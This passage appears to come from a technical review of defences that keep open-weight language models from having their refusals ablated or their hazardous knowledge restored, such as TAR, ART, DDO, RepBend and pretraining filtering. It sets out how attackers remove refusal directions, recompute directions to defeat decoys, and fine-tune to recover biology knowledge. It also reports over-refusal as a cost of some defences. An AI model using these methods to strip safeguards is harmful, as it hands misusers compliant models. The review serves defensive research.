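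| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

SEAM gives very little protection against removing the refusal direction, as expected from its loss function. It makes the unattacked model refuse more reliably, but after the removal, the model complies nearly as often as an undefended one. TAR does noticeably better in this table, especially on BeaverTails.

The results differ between model families. On a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, ablation succeeded on 93% of BeaverTails requests without a defence, 80% with SEAM and 76% with TAR. On a small Qwen model, the rates were 70%, 16% and 26%. Adding prefilling to the edit erased SEAM's lead on Qwen, raising the rate to 63% with SEAM but only 30% with TAR. A defence that withstands one data-free attack in testing may therefore fail against two easy ones combined.

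Kuo and colleagues suggest that TAR resists better because its inner loop suppresses harmful behaviour more strongly. They also plotted each edited model's activations as it answered prompts. Harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart in the TAR model, closer in the SEAM model and closest in the undefended one, which matches the order of resistance. This is suggestive, but the evidence is only a two-dimensional plot of three models. Alternatively, a loss that keeps a model safe at many points around its original weights may happen to cover some of the edited weights too. TAR may also have damaged the model, so that it gives fewer usable answers of any kind.

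### Conflicting figures

TAR's partial resistance is uncertain because two of the paper's tables disagree on what should be the same experiment, ablation of the TAR model. On HarmBench, the main table gives 33%, while a table on attackers who make fewer attempts gives 77%. On AdvBench, the same tables give 62% and 68%. SEAM's figures agree in both tables.

The paper doesn't explain the difference between the two HarmBench figures, but 77% is more believable than 33%. In the second table, an attacker who picks five of the 96 variants at random succeeds on 52% of requests on average. Trying all 96 must succeed at least as often, because they include every possible choice of five, so 33% can't be the result of the full search on the same runs. It is close to the second table's 30% for a single random variant and the main table's 29% for no attack, so perhaps that one cell of the main table reports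 something other than the full search. If 77% is right, TAR still helps, lowering the success rate from 97% for the undefended model to 77%.

The second disagreement is larger. A further table reports ablation of the same kinds of model on BeaverTails, with very different results.

| Defence on Llama 3.1 8B | Success in the main table | Success in the second BeaverTails table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% |
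| SEAM | 73% | 98% |
| TAR | 26% | 83% |

The gap here likely comes from how harmfulness was measured. For the main table, Kuo and colleagues used HarmBench's judge, a 13-billion-parameter model that decides whether each answer is harmful. For the second BeaverTails table, they used a different judge, BeaverDam-7B, on a separate set of BeaverTails prompts. They don't attribute the gap to these differences, and the prompts may matter as well as the judge.

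Changing the judge could plausibly affect TAR's results more than the others'. Judges tend to agree about flat refusals and about fluent, detailed answers to harmful requests. They are more likely to disagree about answers that are vague, muddled or only partly compliant, and a model that has lost some of its ability probably gives more of those. If so, the lower figure may partly reflect poor answers, and the higher one may count answers that would help nobody. Running both judges on the same saved answers would take little work and settle much of this, and reading a sample of the disputed answers would settle more.

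The paper also contains smaller inconsistencies. It reports three different success rates for ablation on BeaverTails against SEAM on the one-billion-parameter Llama model (23%, 38% and 43%), perhaps because the researchers trained or tested it more than once. Differences of 10 or 20 points between defences in this paper are therefore not strong evidence that one is better. Whichever figures are right, the edit makes both defended 8B models comply far more often on BeaverTails and AdvBench, and SEAM offers little resistance on any of the three test sets.

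### What TAR's resistance costs

TAR makes models worse at ordinary tasks, and every group that measured this found a substantial loss.

| Who measured it | Test | Without TAR | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues | MMLU, excluding subjects related to biosecurity | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Kuo and colleagues | MMLU | 68.0 | 47.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | about 45 | about 18 |

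The TAR model in the first row is the one trained to withhold biosecurity knowledge. Part of the drop in the last row occurred because the TAR model often wrote out an answer when the test asked for a letter, and the scoring program marked these answers wrong. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model grade the answers instead, the score rose to 24, still far below the original.

Kuo and colleagues found that TAR lowered the model's MMLU score by more than 20 points, to 47.4. Guessing gives about 25, so the model lost roughly half of what it had scored above chance. Its new score is close to the 45.8 that Wang and colleagues measured for Llama 2 7B, an earlier and generally weaker model, although the two groups may not have run the test in the same way. Few developers would release a model after such a large drop, and few users would choose it over an undefended competitor.

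The loss of ability also makes TAR's resistance harder to interpret, because a less able model is less useful to a criminal, whatever the cause. To test whether TAR protects refusal in particular, one could ablate both a TAR model and a model that had lost the same amount of ability in some other way, then compare the attack success rates. If the rates were similar, the developer could get about the same protection by releasing a smaller model, which would be cheaper to train and run.

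SEAM avoids most of this loss of usefulness. In Kuo and colleagues' test of everyday instructions, which scores how closely an answer matches a reference text, the 8B model scored 31.3 with SEAM, 28.9 with TAR and 31.6 with neither. But SEAM gives the 8B model almost no resistance to the edit. A developer who chose TAR instead for an open-weight release would accept a large loss of usefulness for an uncertain degree of resistance.

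Both methods could in principle do better if their training included the edit, which takes far less compute to simulate than 64 steps of fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues propose a defence of this kind, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which ablates the model during training and penalises the harmful answers that result.

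## Training and editing models to resist directional ablation

Directional ablation only works if an attacker can compute a refusal direction from prompts and the model's refusals depend on that direction. Some developers retrain a model so that its refusals depend less on the direction. Others edit the weights so that the usual calculation gives a direction that has little effect on refusals. Several of these defences prevent nearly all of the standard edit's effect on at least one model, but most do much worse when the attacker changes the method.

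### Longer refusals

Chat models usually refuse in one or two stock sentences. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this uniformity makes refusal easy to remove, because short, stock refusals produce a concentrated signal in the activations. They trained three small models to refuse at length. GPT-4o wrote new answers to 4,289 harmful prompts, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. When someone asks how to fake the sender of an email, for example, the retrained model explains what email spoofing is, declines to give techniques, and says why. The researchers added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers to keep the models useful.

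They then computed new refusal directions from each retrained model. Among the edits that left at least 70% of answers coherent, they kept the one that weakened refusal most. The table gives the percentage of 550 harmful questions that each model refused.

| Model | Ordinary refusals, before and after ablation | Extended refusals, before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 92.7 |
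| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 90.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 96.7 |

The edit cut the ordinary models' refusal rates by 78 to 80 percentage points and the retrained models' by at most about 9. Before any attack, the new training lowered MMLU scores by roughly a point. The edit also damaged the retrained models more. Llama 2 with extended refusals fell from 46.4 to 41.8 on MMLU, and about a tenth of its answers became incoherent, whereas the edited original stayed fully coherent. This helps the defender because the attacker ends up with a worse model that still refuses.

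It is less clear why the method works. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and found that ablation shrank it less in the retrained models. They think this is why those models keep refusing. But after ablation, the original Llama 2 had a distance of 83.3 and refused 20.7% of requests, while the retrained version had a distance of 61.0 and refused 92.7%, so the distance alone can't explain the difference in refusals. The main experiments also covered only models of at most seven billion parameters and used only the standard edit, so they don't show what would happen if an attacker knew about the new format and adjusted to it.

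### Training with the direction removed

A more direct approach is to train the model to refuse even when its refusal direction has been removed. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) describes a method, ReFAT, that removes the direction from the model's activations on some training steps while training it to refuse harmful requests. Because the direction shifts as the model learns, ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from a small sample of harmful and harmless instructions.

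Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies this idea more broadly, without assuming that the attacker will remove one known direction. At each step, it searches for the small change to the activations that makes an undesirable answer most likely, then trains the model to behave well despite that change.

ART, the method that Kuo and colleagues propose, simulates the weight edit itself. The program ablates a copy of the model, choosing the version of the edit that makes harmful answers most likely, and then updates the original weights θ using two losses:

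$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ar}} = -\log\left(\mathrm{CE}(f_{\tilde\theta}(y^-),\, y^-) + \varepsilon\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}} = \mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(y^+),\, y^+)$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\gamma_{\text{ar}}\, \nabla_{\tilde\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{ar}} + \gamma_{\text{ret}}\, \nabla_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}\right)$$

$\tilde\theta$ is the weights of the ablated copy, $y^-$ is a harmful answer and $y^+$ is an acceptable one. CE is cross-entropy, the usual next-token loss. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite, and the γs set the balance between the terms. Lowering the first loss makes the ablated copy less likely to produce harmful answers. As in TAR, the program computes a gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. The defender needs harmful answers for this training, although the attacker doesn't need any.

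On Gemma 3 1B, ART reduced the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49%, and that of ablation combined with prefilling from 96% to 67%. On Llama 3.1 8B, ART reduced the success rate of ablation from 99% to 65% but had no effect on harmful fine-tuning, which succeeded 76.6% of the time without ART and 76.8% with it.

Adding ART to another defence helped only in some cases. On the Llama model, TAR and ART together held the success rate of ablation to 67% and of fine-tuning to 43%, the best combined result in the paper. On the Gemma model, ablation succeeded 64% of the time against SEAM with ART and 55% against TAR with ART, but only 49% against ART alone.

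ART also made the Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless instructions, up from none. Kuo and colleagues deliberately kept the training short and suggest that more data and more frequent simulated edits could help. An attacker who tries several versions of the edit still gets harmful answers to about half of the requests on the small model and two thirds on the larger one.

### Disrupting harmful answers

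Removing a model's refusals gains an attacker little if the model can't write a coherent harmful answer. *Circuit breakers*, a 2024 method, fine-tunes a model so that its activations on harmful text move towards a random or unrelated target. A second loss term penalizes changes to its activations on harmless text. If the model starts a harmful answer, its output should then become incoherent.

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, developed this into a method called RepBend. They train a copy *M′* of the original model *M* to minimise

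$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_s \rVert - \alpha \lVert v_u \rVert - \beta\, \mathrm{cos\_sim}(A_u) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}(M \,\|\, M')$$

The vector $v_s$ is the change training makes to the activations on safe text, and $v_u$ is the change on unsafe text. The first two terms keep $v_s$ small and make $v_u$ large. The third makes the activations for different unsafe prompts, $A_u$, resemble one another, so that the model refuses consistently instead of producing random text. The last term keeps the copy's predictions on safe prompts close to the original model's.

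On Llama 3 8B, RepBend cut the average success rate of eight jailbreak methods from 34.0% to 3.1%, while the average score on eight ability tests fell only from 67.1 to 65.9. When Yousefpour and colleagues forced a RepBend model to begin with a compliant opening, it drifted into random words that it predicted with low confidence. The researchers also report that RepBend can produce gibberish and is sometimes sensitive to its training settings, and that fine-tuning a RepBend model on unsafe data brings the harmful content back.

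### Giving the refusal signal another form

The remaining two defences edit the weights directly, and both aim at the attacker's calculation. In Truong's method, the parts of a model that normally write the refusal signal into the residual stream write a small random vector, the *alias*, in its place. If **r** is the refusal direction and **a** is the alias, the simplest version changes each writing matrix *W* to

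$$W' = W + (\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{r}^{\top} W$$

Suppose **r** is (1, 0, 0) and **a** is (0, 0, 0.1). A layer that would have written (2, 5, 1) has a refusal signal of 2, so it now writes (0, 5, 1.2). The extra 0.2 in the third position would not trigger refusal in later layers, so Truong also corrects the matrices that read the stream to make them respond to the altered activations roughly as they did to the originals. The model should still refuse, but the signal is smaller and in an unexpected place.

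The results are on a refusal score, where higher means more refusal, so the gains are points on that scale and not percentages.

| Model | Score before ablation, undefended | Score after ablation, undefended | Score after ablation, with aliases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.03 | 5.69 | 7.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.12 | −16.01 | −1.31 |

The gain is 2.16 points on Llama and 14.70 on Gemma. Despite the larger gain, the defended Gemma model still ends up with a negative score, which Truong reads as partial success for the attack. Truong's version of the attack may have been weak on Llama, because even the undefended model kept more than half of its score, whereas Muhamed and colleagues used standard ablation to make an undefended Llama 3 8B comply with about 85% of harmful requests. Truong also reports the share of harmful answers from each model, but those figures presumably describe the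 models before ablation, because the undefended Gemma model scores 2% despite its collapsed refusal score.

The aliases did little harm to Llama's performance, but they reduced Gemma's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 56.2% to 33.6% and its MMLU score by almost five points. Truong tested only one attack and acknowledges that a more sophisticated search might find the hidden signal. He intends the method for developers who have not yet released the original weights.

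### Planting a decoy

Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), the method from Muhamed and colleagues, leaves the refusal signal in place and puts a much larger signal beside it. The MLP part of each transformer layer contains thousands of neurons, small units that read something from the residual stream and write a vector back. DDO adds no neurons. It takes over a few existing ones that contribute little, at or before the layers where refusal forms. Each rewritten neuron reads *a*, the strength of the activation along the refusal direction, and writes a multiple of a decoy vector **u** that is perpendicular to it:

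$$\delta = s\,\beta a^2 \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta a}}\; \mathbf{u}$$

The constants *s* and β set the strength of the response. The fraction is close to 0 when *a* is strongly negative and close to 1 when *a* is strongly positive, so the neuron writes a much larger decoy for prompts with a strong refusal signal than for others. An attacker who subtracts the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gets a direction that is mostly decoy. Removing that direction should leave the model able to refuse.

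The defence depends heavily on the choice of **u**. With random perpendicular decoys, standard ablation still succeeded on 72.3% of requests, compared with 85.1% for the undefended model. Muhamed and colleagues instead choose the decoys by gradient descent, with the rest of the model frozen, which cut the success rate to 1.8%. Their loss rewards refusing harmful requests, starting those refusals with a refusing word, and answering harmless requests as before. It also includes a simulated attack and penalises any change the ablation makes to the model's answers.

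### The bound and what it leaves open

Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how closely the attacker's directions can match the refusal directions. They put the differences between harmful and harmless activations into a matrix *C* and assume the attacker removes the *k* strongest directions of *C*. For the standard edit, *C* has a single column, the difference of means, and *k* is 1.

Now split *C* into the part that comes from the decoys and everything else. Let $\sigma_k$ be the strength of the *k*-th strongest decoy direction, ρ the size of everything else, and $\rho_{\mathcal{R}}$ the size of the portion of "everything else" that lies along refusal. If the decoys are exactly perpendicular to refusal and $\sigma_k$ is greater than ρ, then

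$$\text{overlap} \leq \frac{\rho_{\mathcal{R}}}{\sigma_k - \rho}$$

An overlap of 0 means the attacker's directions are perpendicular to refusal, and an overlap of 1 means they share a direction with it. The proof first shows that the overlap can't exceed the refusal signal in *C* divided by the strength of the weakest direction the attacker removes. The decoys add nothing to the refusal signal, so the numerator is $\rho_{\mathcal{R}}$. The other material can weaken a decoy direction by at most its own size, which gives the denominator.

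With $\rho_{\mathcal{R}} = 1$ and ρ = 2, a decoy of strength 12 limits the overlap to 1/(12 − 2) = 0.1. The limit rises to 1/(4 − 2) = 0.5 at strength 4 and to 1 at strength 3, where it no longer restricts the overlap.

Protecting against an attacker who removes several directions requires several strong decoys. If their total strength is limited to *B*, then $\sigma_k$ can be at most $B/\sqrt{k}$. For example, a total strength of 12 allows one decoy of strength 12 or four of strength 6. With four, the limit on the overlap rises to 1/(6 − 2) = 0.25.

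The experiments support only part of this trade-off. When the attacker removed one direction, going from one decoy to four per layer raised the attack's success rate from 10% to 27%. The evidence for larger edits conflicts, with two tables in the paper giving 5% and 39% for what appears to be the same attack on a model with one decoy per layer. In the second table, an attacker who removed enough directions at once succeeded on 79% of requests, nearly the 80% seen on the undefended model.

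Refusal can also be lost even when the attacker's direction overlaps little with the refusal direction. Suppose harmful requests produce an average refusal signal of 3 and an average decoy signal of 30, written (3, 30), while harmless requests average (0, 0). The attacker's direction is then about (0.1, 0.995), which has an overlap of 0.1 with refusal. Removing it from (3, 30) leaves (0, 0), because (3, 30) lies along that direction. Removing the difference-of-means direction always makes the two averages equal, however large the decoy is.

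The squared term in DDO plausibly lets some of the refusal signal survive. An attacker removes directions at many layers, so an earlier removal may already have weakened the signal. If it has halved, from 3 to 1.5, a decoy proportional to the signal would also halve, giving (1.5, 15), and removing the attacker's direction would again remove everything. A decoy that grows with the square of the signal would fall to a quarter, giving (1.5, 7.5). Removing the attacker's direction would then leave a refusal signal of about 0.74, roughly half of the 1.5.

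The toy calculation fits the results for simpler designs. Muhamed and colleagues tried a decoy proportional to the refusal signal and a rotation of the refusal direction. Once the attacker recomputed the direction, ablation succeeded on 92% of requests with the decoy and 68% with the rotation. Truong's aliases are also a linear change, although neither paper tests the other's method.

### Three attacks on the same model

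Muhamed and colleagues compared DDO with several trained defences on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using weights that other researchers had released. Besides standard ablation, they tried an automated search that tests many weight edits and keeps the most successful, and an attack that recomputes the direction after each removal and then removes more. The figures are percentages. The second column shows how often each model fully answered harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a process in Linux.

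| Defence | Harmless look-alikes answered | Success of standard ablation | Success of automated search | Worst case under repeated re-estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 73 |
| Circuit breakers | 95.6 | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 |
| LAT | 20.8 | 6.8 | 82.3 | not reported |
| ReFAT | 60.4 | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 |
| RepBend | 98.4 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 |
| DDO | 91.6 | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 |

The rates in the last column come from a single judge model, while those in the two columns before it are averages over three judges, so rates can be compared within a column but not across a row. The 65% is also for a version of DDO that uses eight groups of decoys instead of one.

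Under standard ablation, all five defences look excellent, and the differences between them are too small to guide a developer's choice. Against the automated search, ReFAT and LAT give almost no protection, DDO and circuit breakers give a good deal, and RepBend gives nearly complete protection.

Muhamed and colleagues suggest that RepBend does well because training can entangle refusal with many parameters, while a direct edit like DDO's is easier to locate and undo. That can't be the whole explanation, because ReFAT and LAT are also trained defences and fail.

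Repeated re-estimation brings every defence it was tried on above 50%. Circuit breakers came out two points worse than no defence, a difference too small to mean much. These results are consistent with the bound on DDO, which covers a fixed set of differences between harmful and harmless prompts. Muhamed and colleagues say the bound guarantees nothing once the attacker starts recomputing those differences.

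### How good a model the attacker gets

The success rates don't measure how well the attacked model still works. After each round of re-estimation, Muhamed and colleagues also measured conversational ability on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 gives answers to 80 multi-turn questions a score out of 10. The unattacked models scored between 7.4 and 7.9. Sorting the rounds by MT-Bench score shows the highest success rate an attacker can get while keeping the model at or above a given quality.

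| Defence | Score of at least 7 | Score of at least 6 | Any score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Circuit breakers | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| RepBend | 43% | 58% | 58% |
| ReFAT | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| DDO, eight groups of decoys | 28% | 65% | 65% |
| DDO, the same with other settings | 31% | 52% | 75% |

DDO looks better here than in the previous table. Against DDO, an attacker who wants a model about as good as the original gets harmful answers to less than a third of requests, and has to accept a noticeably worse model to get more. Circuit breakers fail even when the attacker insists on keeping the model's quality. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary and the scores are noisy. RepBend's model scored higher after two rounds of attack (8.29) than before the first (7.69), so a difference of a few tenths of a point isn't enough to rank one defence above another.

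ReFAT's zeros mean that no attacked version of the model reached the required quality. A single ablation cut its score from 7.37 to 2.46, so the low success rate under standard ablation partly reflects a model that could no longer answer anything well. But an attacker can try a different edit. The automated search found one that succeeded on 85.3% of requests, and Muhamed and colleagues don't list it among the edits that badly changed the model's answers to harmless prompts. A low success rate caused by damage to the model may therefore last only until someone finds a less damaging edit.

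### A second hidden assumption

Defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that attackers need harmful examples. DDO and refusal aliases don't, but they do assume that attackers will keep estimating the refusal direction from the difference of means on the released model, which is the calculation these defences corrupt. The activations must still contain the information that a request is harmful, or the model couldn't refuse.

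In tests, DDO's protection depended heavily on this assumption. When an attacker kept the same method but increased the number of harmful prompts from 32 to 1,024, with as many harmless ones, the success rate stayed between 6% and 12%. The decoy biases the estimate, and more data doesn't correct a bias. Attempts to identify the rewritten neurons and switch them off raised the success rate to 17% at most. But when the attacker chose directions differently, the rate reached 65% to 79%.

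Training-based defences can depend on a similar assumption. ReFAT trains a model against the removal of the direction computed during training, and ART trains it against the edits simulated during training. In tests of extended refusals and aliases, researchers recomputed the direction on the defended model, which is the minimum for a fair test, but they used the same formula each time.

Misleading the estimate still has some value. Muhamed and colleagues designed DDO to defend against people who download a model and run a ready-made procedure on it, which they consider the main way open-weight models are tampered with. Against the standard edit, 1.8% instead of 85.1% is a large improvement. A developer can reasonably say that such a defence stops a common procedure, but not that it makes the model's refusals difficult to remove.

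### Results on other models

The trained defences in the Llama comparison came from their developers or other outside groups. For five more model families, Muhamed and colleagues trained the competing defences themselves. Success rates for standard ablation varied widely.

| Model | None | Circuit breakers | RepBend | LAT | ReFAT | DDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 1.5 9B | 84.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
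| Qwen3 8B | 90.7% | 77.6% | 24.8% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.5% | 65.0% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3% | 35.2% | 81.0% | 4.2% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 87.0% | 6.5% | 13.3% | 59.2% | 52.9% | 2.0% |

A good result on Llama evidently doesn't carry over to other models. RepBend, the strongest defence on Llama against the automated search, barely helped Mistral against the simplest edit. Truong found that circuit breakers made no difference on Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3 8B, although Muhamed and colleagues measured a drop from 85.1% to 1.1% on Llama 3 8B. The two studies may have measured different things. Circuit breakers are meant to spoil harmful answers, and a refusal score doesn't count a spoiled answer as a success unless it is also a refusal.

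The table probably overstates DDO's advantage. Its developers tried 30 settings per model for their own method and three to five for each competitor, and a more experienced team might have trained RepBend better on Mistral. Some of the zeros also have no practical value, because LAT left the Yi and Qwen models with conversation scores of 1.00 and 2.35 and so with little ability left to protect.

### Costs for ordinary users

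Over-refusal is the most visible drawback. A developer could make any model look robust by having it refuse most requests. The LAT version of Llama fully answered only 20.8% of the harmless look-alike questions, and the ReFAT version 60.4%, compared with 94.8% for the original. DDO's rate was 91.6%, and a further edit raised it to 99.2%. That edit uses the attacker's technique to find the direction associated with wrongly refusing harmless requests and project it out of the weights. The edit also raised the success rate of the automated search from 18.0% to 22.3%.

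Some defences made models comply with more harmful requests even when nobody was attacking them. With circuit breakers, Llama 3 8B complied with 11.3% of plain harmful requests, up from 3.8%. Yi 1.5 9B's rate rose from 27.0% to 50.3% with circuit breakers and to 44.3% with RepBend. Most users never edit a model, so this increase could outweigh the benefit of resisting the few who do.

Even without an attack, DDO lowered the share of harmful requests that Mistral 7B refused in recognisable words from 58% to 18%. Yet on another test set, the share of answers that judges rated harmful also fell, from 40.6% to 5.7%. The model may be giving harmless or evasive answers instead of refusing. Either way, the low attack success rate on Mistral isn't good evidence that its refusals survived.

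One run of DDO takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defences. Thirty runs to find good settings would take about an hour, which is still practical for a small company that adapts someone else's model. The short run time matters because a defence has to be reapplied to every new version of a model.

### Attackers who can also fine-tune

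Muhamed and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from DDO's threat model and don't test it. Someone who can edit the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model can usually fine-tune it too, and DDO's loss gives no particular reason to expect the model to resist fine-tuning. RepBend and ART don't stop fine-tuning.

TAR and SEAM defend against harmful fine-tuning but not ablation, so it makes sense to combine one of them with a defence against ablation. The best-tested combination, TAR with ART, still let ablation succeed on two thirds of requests, and TAR makes models much worse at ordinary tasks. All of these methods also leave the dangerous knowledge in the weights.

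## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Directional ablation can uncover knowledge already in the weights, but it can't add any. If a model never learned a dangerous subject, the attacker has to teach it. The assumption that attackers need data therefore holds here, though it fails for refusal. The data they need are papers and textbooks rather than harmful requests with compliant answers.

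Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model during pretraining has so far worked much better than trying to remove it from a finished model.

### Filtering the pretraining text

O'Brien and colleagues removed biology text that might help someone make a biological weapon from their training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024).

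Their filter has two stages. To prepare for the first, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects, which gave a list of 6,178 terms after checking. The first stage searched the pretraining text for those terms and sent documents with fewer than two of them, over 90% of the total, straight into the training set. In the second stage, a classifier, which is a small language model trained on labelled examples, read the remaining documents and decided which to drop. The whole process used less than 1% as much compute as training.

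On a mixed test set, the keyword list flagged 98% of the documents it should have, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on the unwanted subjects. The classifier is meant to restore the harmless ones, but the main experiments made little use of it. Both filtered models used the list alone for the first 500 billion tokens, which removed 8.4% of the documents. For the final 50 billion tokens, one model still used the list alone, while the other added the classifier.

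Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on tests of general knowledge. The table shows the percentage of WMDP-Bio questions each model answered correctly; guessing would give 25%.

| Questions | No filter | Keyword list throughout | Classifier in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| Without those that are easy to guess | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |

The second row matters because many of the questions can be answered from the answer choices alone. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, and three other language models all picked the correct answer to 405 questions without seeing the question text. When O'Brien and colleagues had the models rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

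Even the unfiltered model scored only 43.2% on the harder questions, compared with 64.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. The filtering therefore excluded only a modest amount of knowledge, and a developer of a stronger model would have more to keep out.

### How much training the filtered models resisted

O'Brien and colleagues tampered with the models in three ways. They fine-tuned the models on biology text related to the threats, fine-tuned them on harmless Wikipedia text, and optimised changes to their activations to make them answer correctly. They didn't try directional ablation, but these pretrained models had no refusal training for it to remove. The omission matters more for the versions that combined filtering with circuit breakers, since a weight edit might remove the circuit breakers and leave only the filtering.

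The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text, over ten times more than the defences O'Brien and colleagues added after pretraining. Training on Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breakers. The changes to activations raised scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models rated each answer separately. The researchers suspect that this attack taught the models to guess better.

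The ten-thousand-step attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, so the number of steps is not a large obstacle in itself. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training text, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. That figure includes writing the questions, which an attacker wouldn't need, but WMDP also deliberately leaves out the most dangerous material, which may cost more to produce.

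O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering alone by training models on false biology. They had another model rewrite the unwanted documents with wrong facts, then mixed these versions into the last stage of pretraining. This didn't make the filtered models clearly more resistant, and it often raised their scores on the biology questions. The false documents may have taught the models enough of the field's vocabulary to guess better.

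### SGTM: giving the knowledge a place to go

Filtering depends on labels, and labels for billions of documents are never fully accurate. For example, an article about farming may contain several paragraphs of biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) proposed selective gradient masking (SGTM), a method that tolerates such errors. SGTM trains the model on the unwanted subject but confines what the model learns about it to a small set of weights, which the developer later deletes.

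Let $\theta_b$ be the weights reserved for biology and $\theta_r$ all the others. When the model trains on an article labelled as biology, only the reserved weights change:

$$\Delta\theta_b = -\eta\, \nabla_{\theta_b}\ell, \qquad \Delta\theta_r = 0$$

Here η is the step size and ℓ is the usual next-token loss. On some of the text labelled as other subjects, the program sets $\theta_b$ to zero so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. It trains all the weights normally on the remaining text. After training, the developer permanently sets $\theta_b$ to zero.

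Mislabelled biology does less damage under this scheme because it mostly changes the weights that already handle biology. Shilov and colleagues measured the effect by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leak of less than 1% of the unlabelled text. The leak shrank as the models grew, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

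They then removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia and fine-tuned it on biology articles until it predicted such articles as well as a model trained on everything. RMU in this table is a method for removing knowledge after pretraining.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
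| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM was no harder to reverse than strict filtering. It removed more biology knowledge than strict filtering and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, but it takes about 5% more computing to reach the same general performance.

### DETER: training against the subject

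Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go further than leaving a subject out and repeatedly train the model to be bad at it. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous field and filtered out the most medical fifth of the pretraining text. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on what remained, they took one step in the opposite direction on a set of the removed documents, $D_F$. In its simplest form, the step is

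$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; D_F)$$

Ordinary training subtracts the gradient to make text more predictable to the model. This step adds the gradient, which makes medical text less predictable, and *c* sets the size of the change. Such gradient ascent tends to damage a finished model's general abilities, but it did little damage during pretraining, perhaps because the ordinary steps in between kept reinforcing useful predictions.

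Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed archive. The table shows how many million tokens each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering word by word | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
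| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, undoing DETER took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone, and DETER's lead grew with model size. But that was still only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining, and the attack undid the safeguard in every model in the table. On medical exam questions, word-by-word filtering had caught up with DETER by the end of the attack, so the 20-fold advantage may apply mainly to performance on medical papers. Each model was also pretrained only once, so the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain.

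### Why filtering looks strong in one study and weak in another

An attacker undid filtering with 0.10 million tokens in one study and needed 85 to 92 million in another. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 305 million tokens.

| Study | Subject removed | Parameters | What counts as recovery | Tokens needed after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion | Correct answers about specialised facts | Resisted all 305 million |
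| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | Predicting Wikipedia biology articles as well as an unfiltered model | 85 to 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1.03 billion | Predicting PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model | 0.10 million |

Most of the gap probably comes from the recovery threshold. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model learned medicine from educational web pages, but the test used PubMed papers, and the attacker trained on PubMed papers too. A short run of this training can teach a model how medical papers are worded, which improves its predictions without teaching it much medicine.

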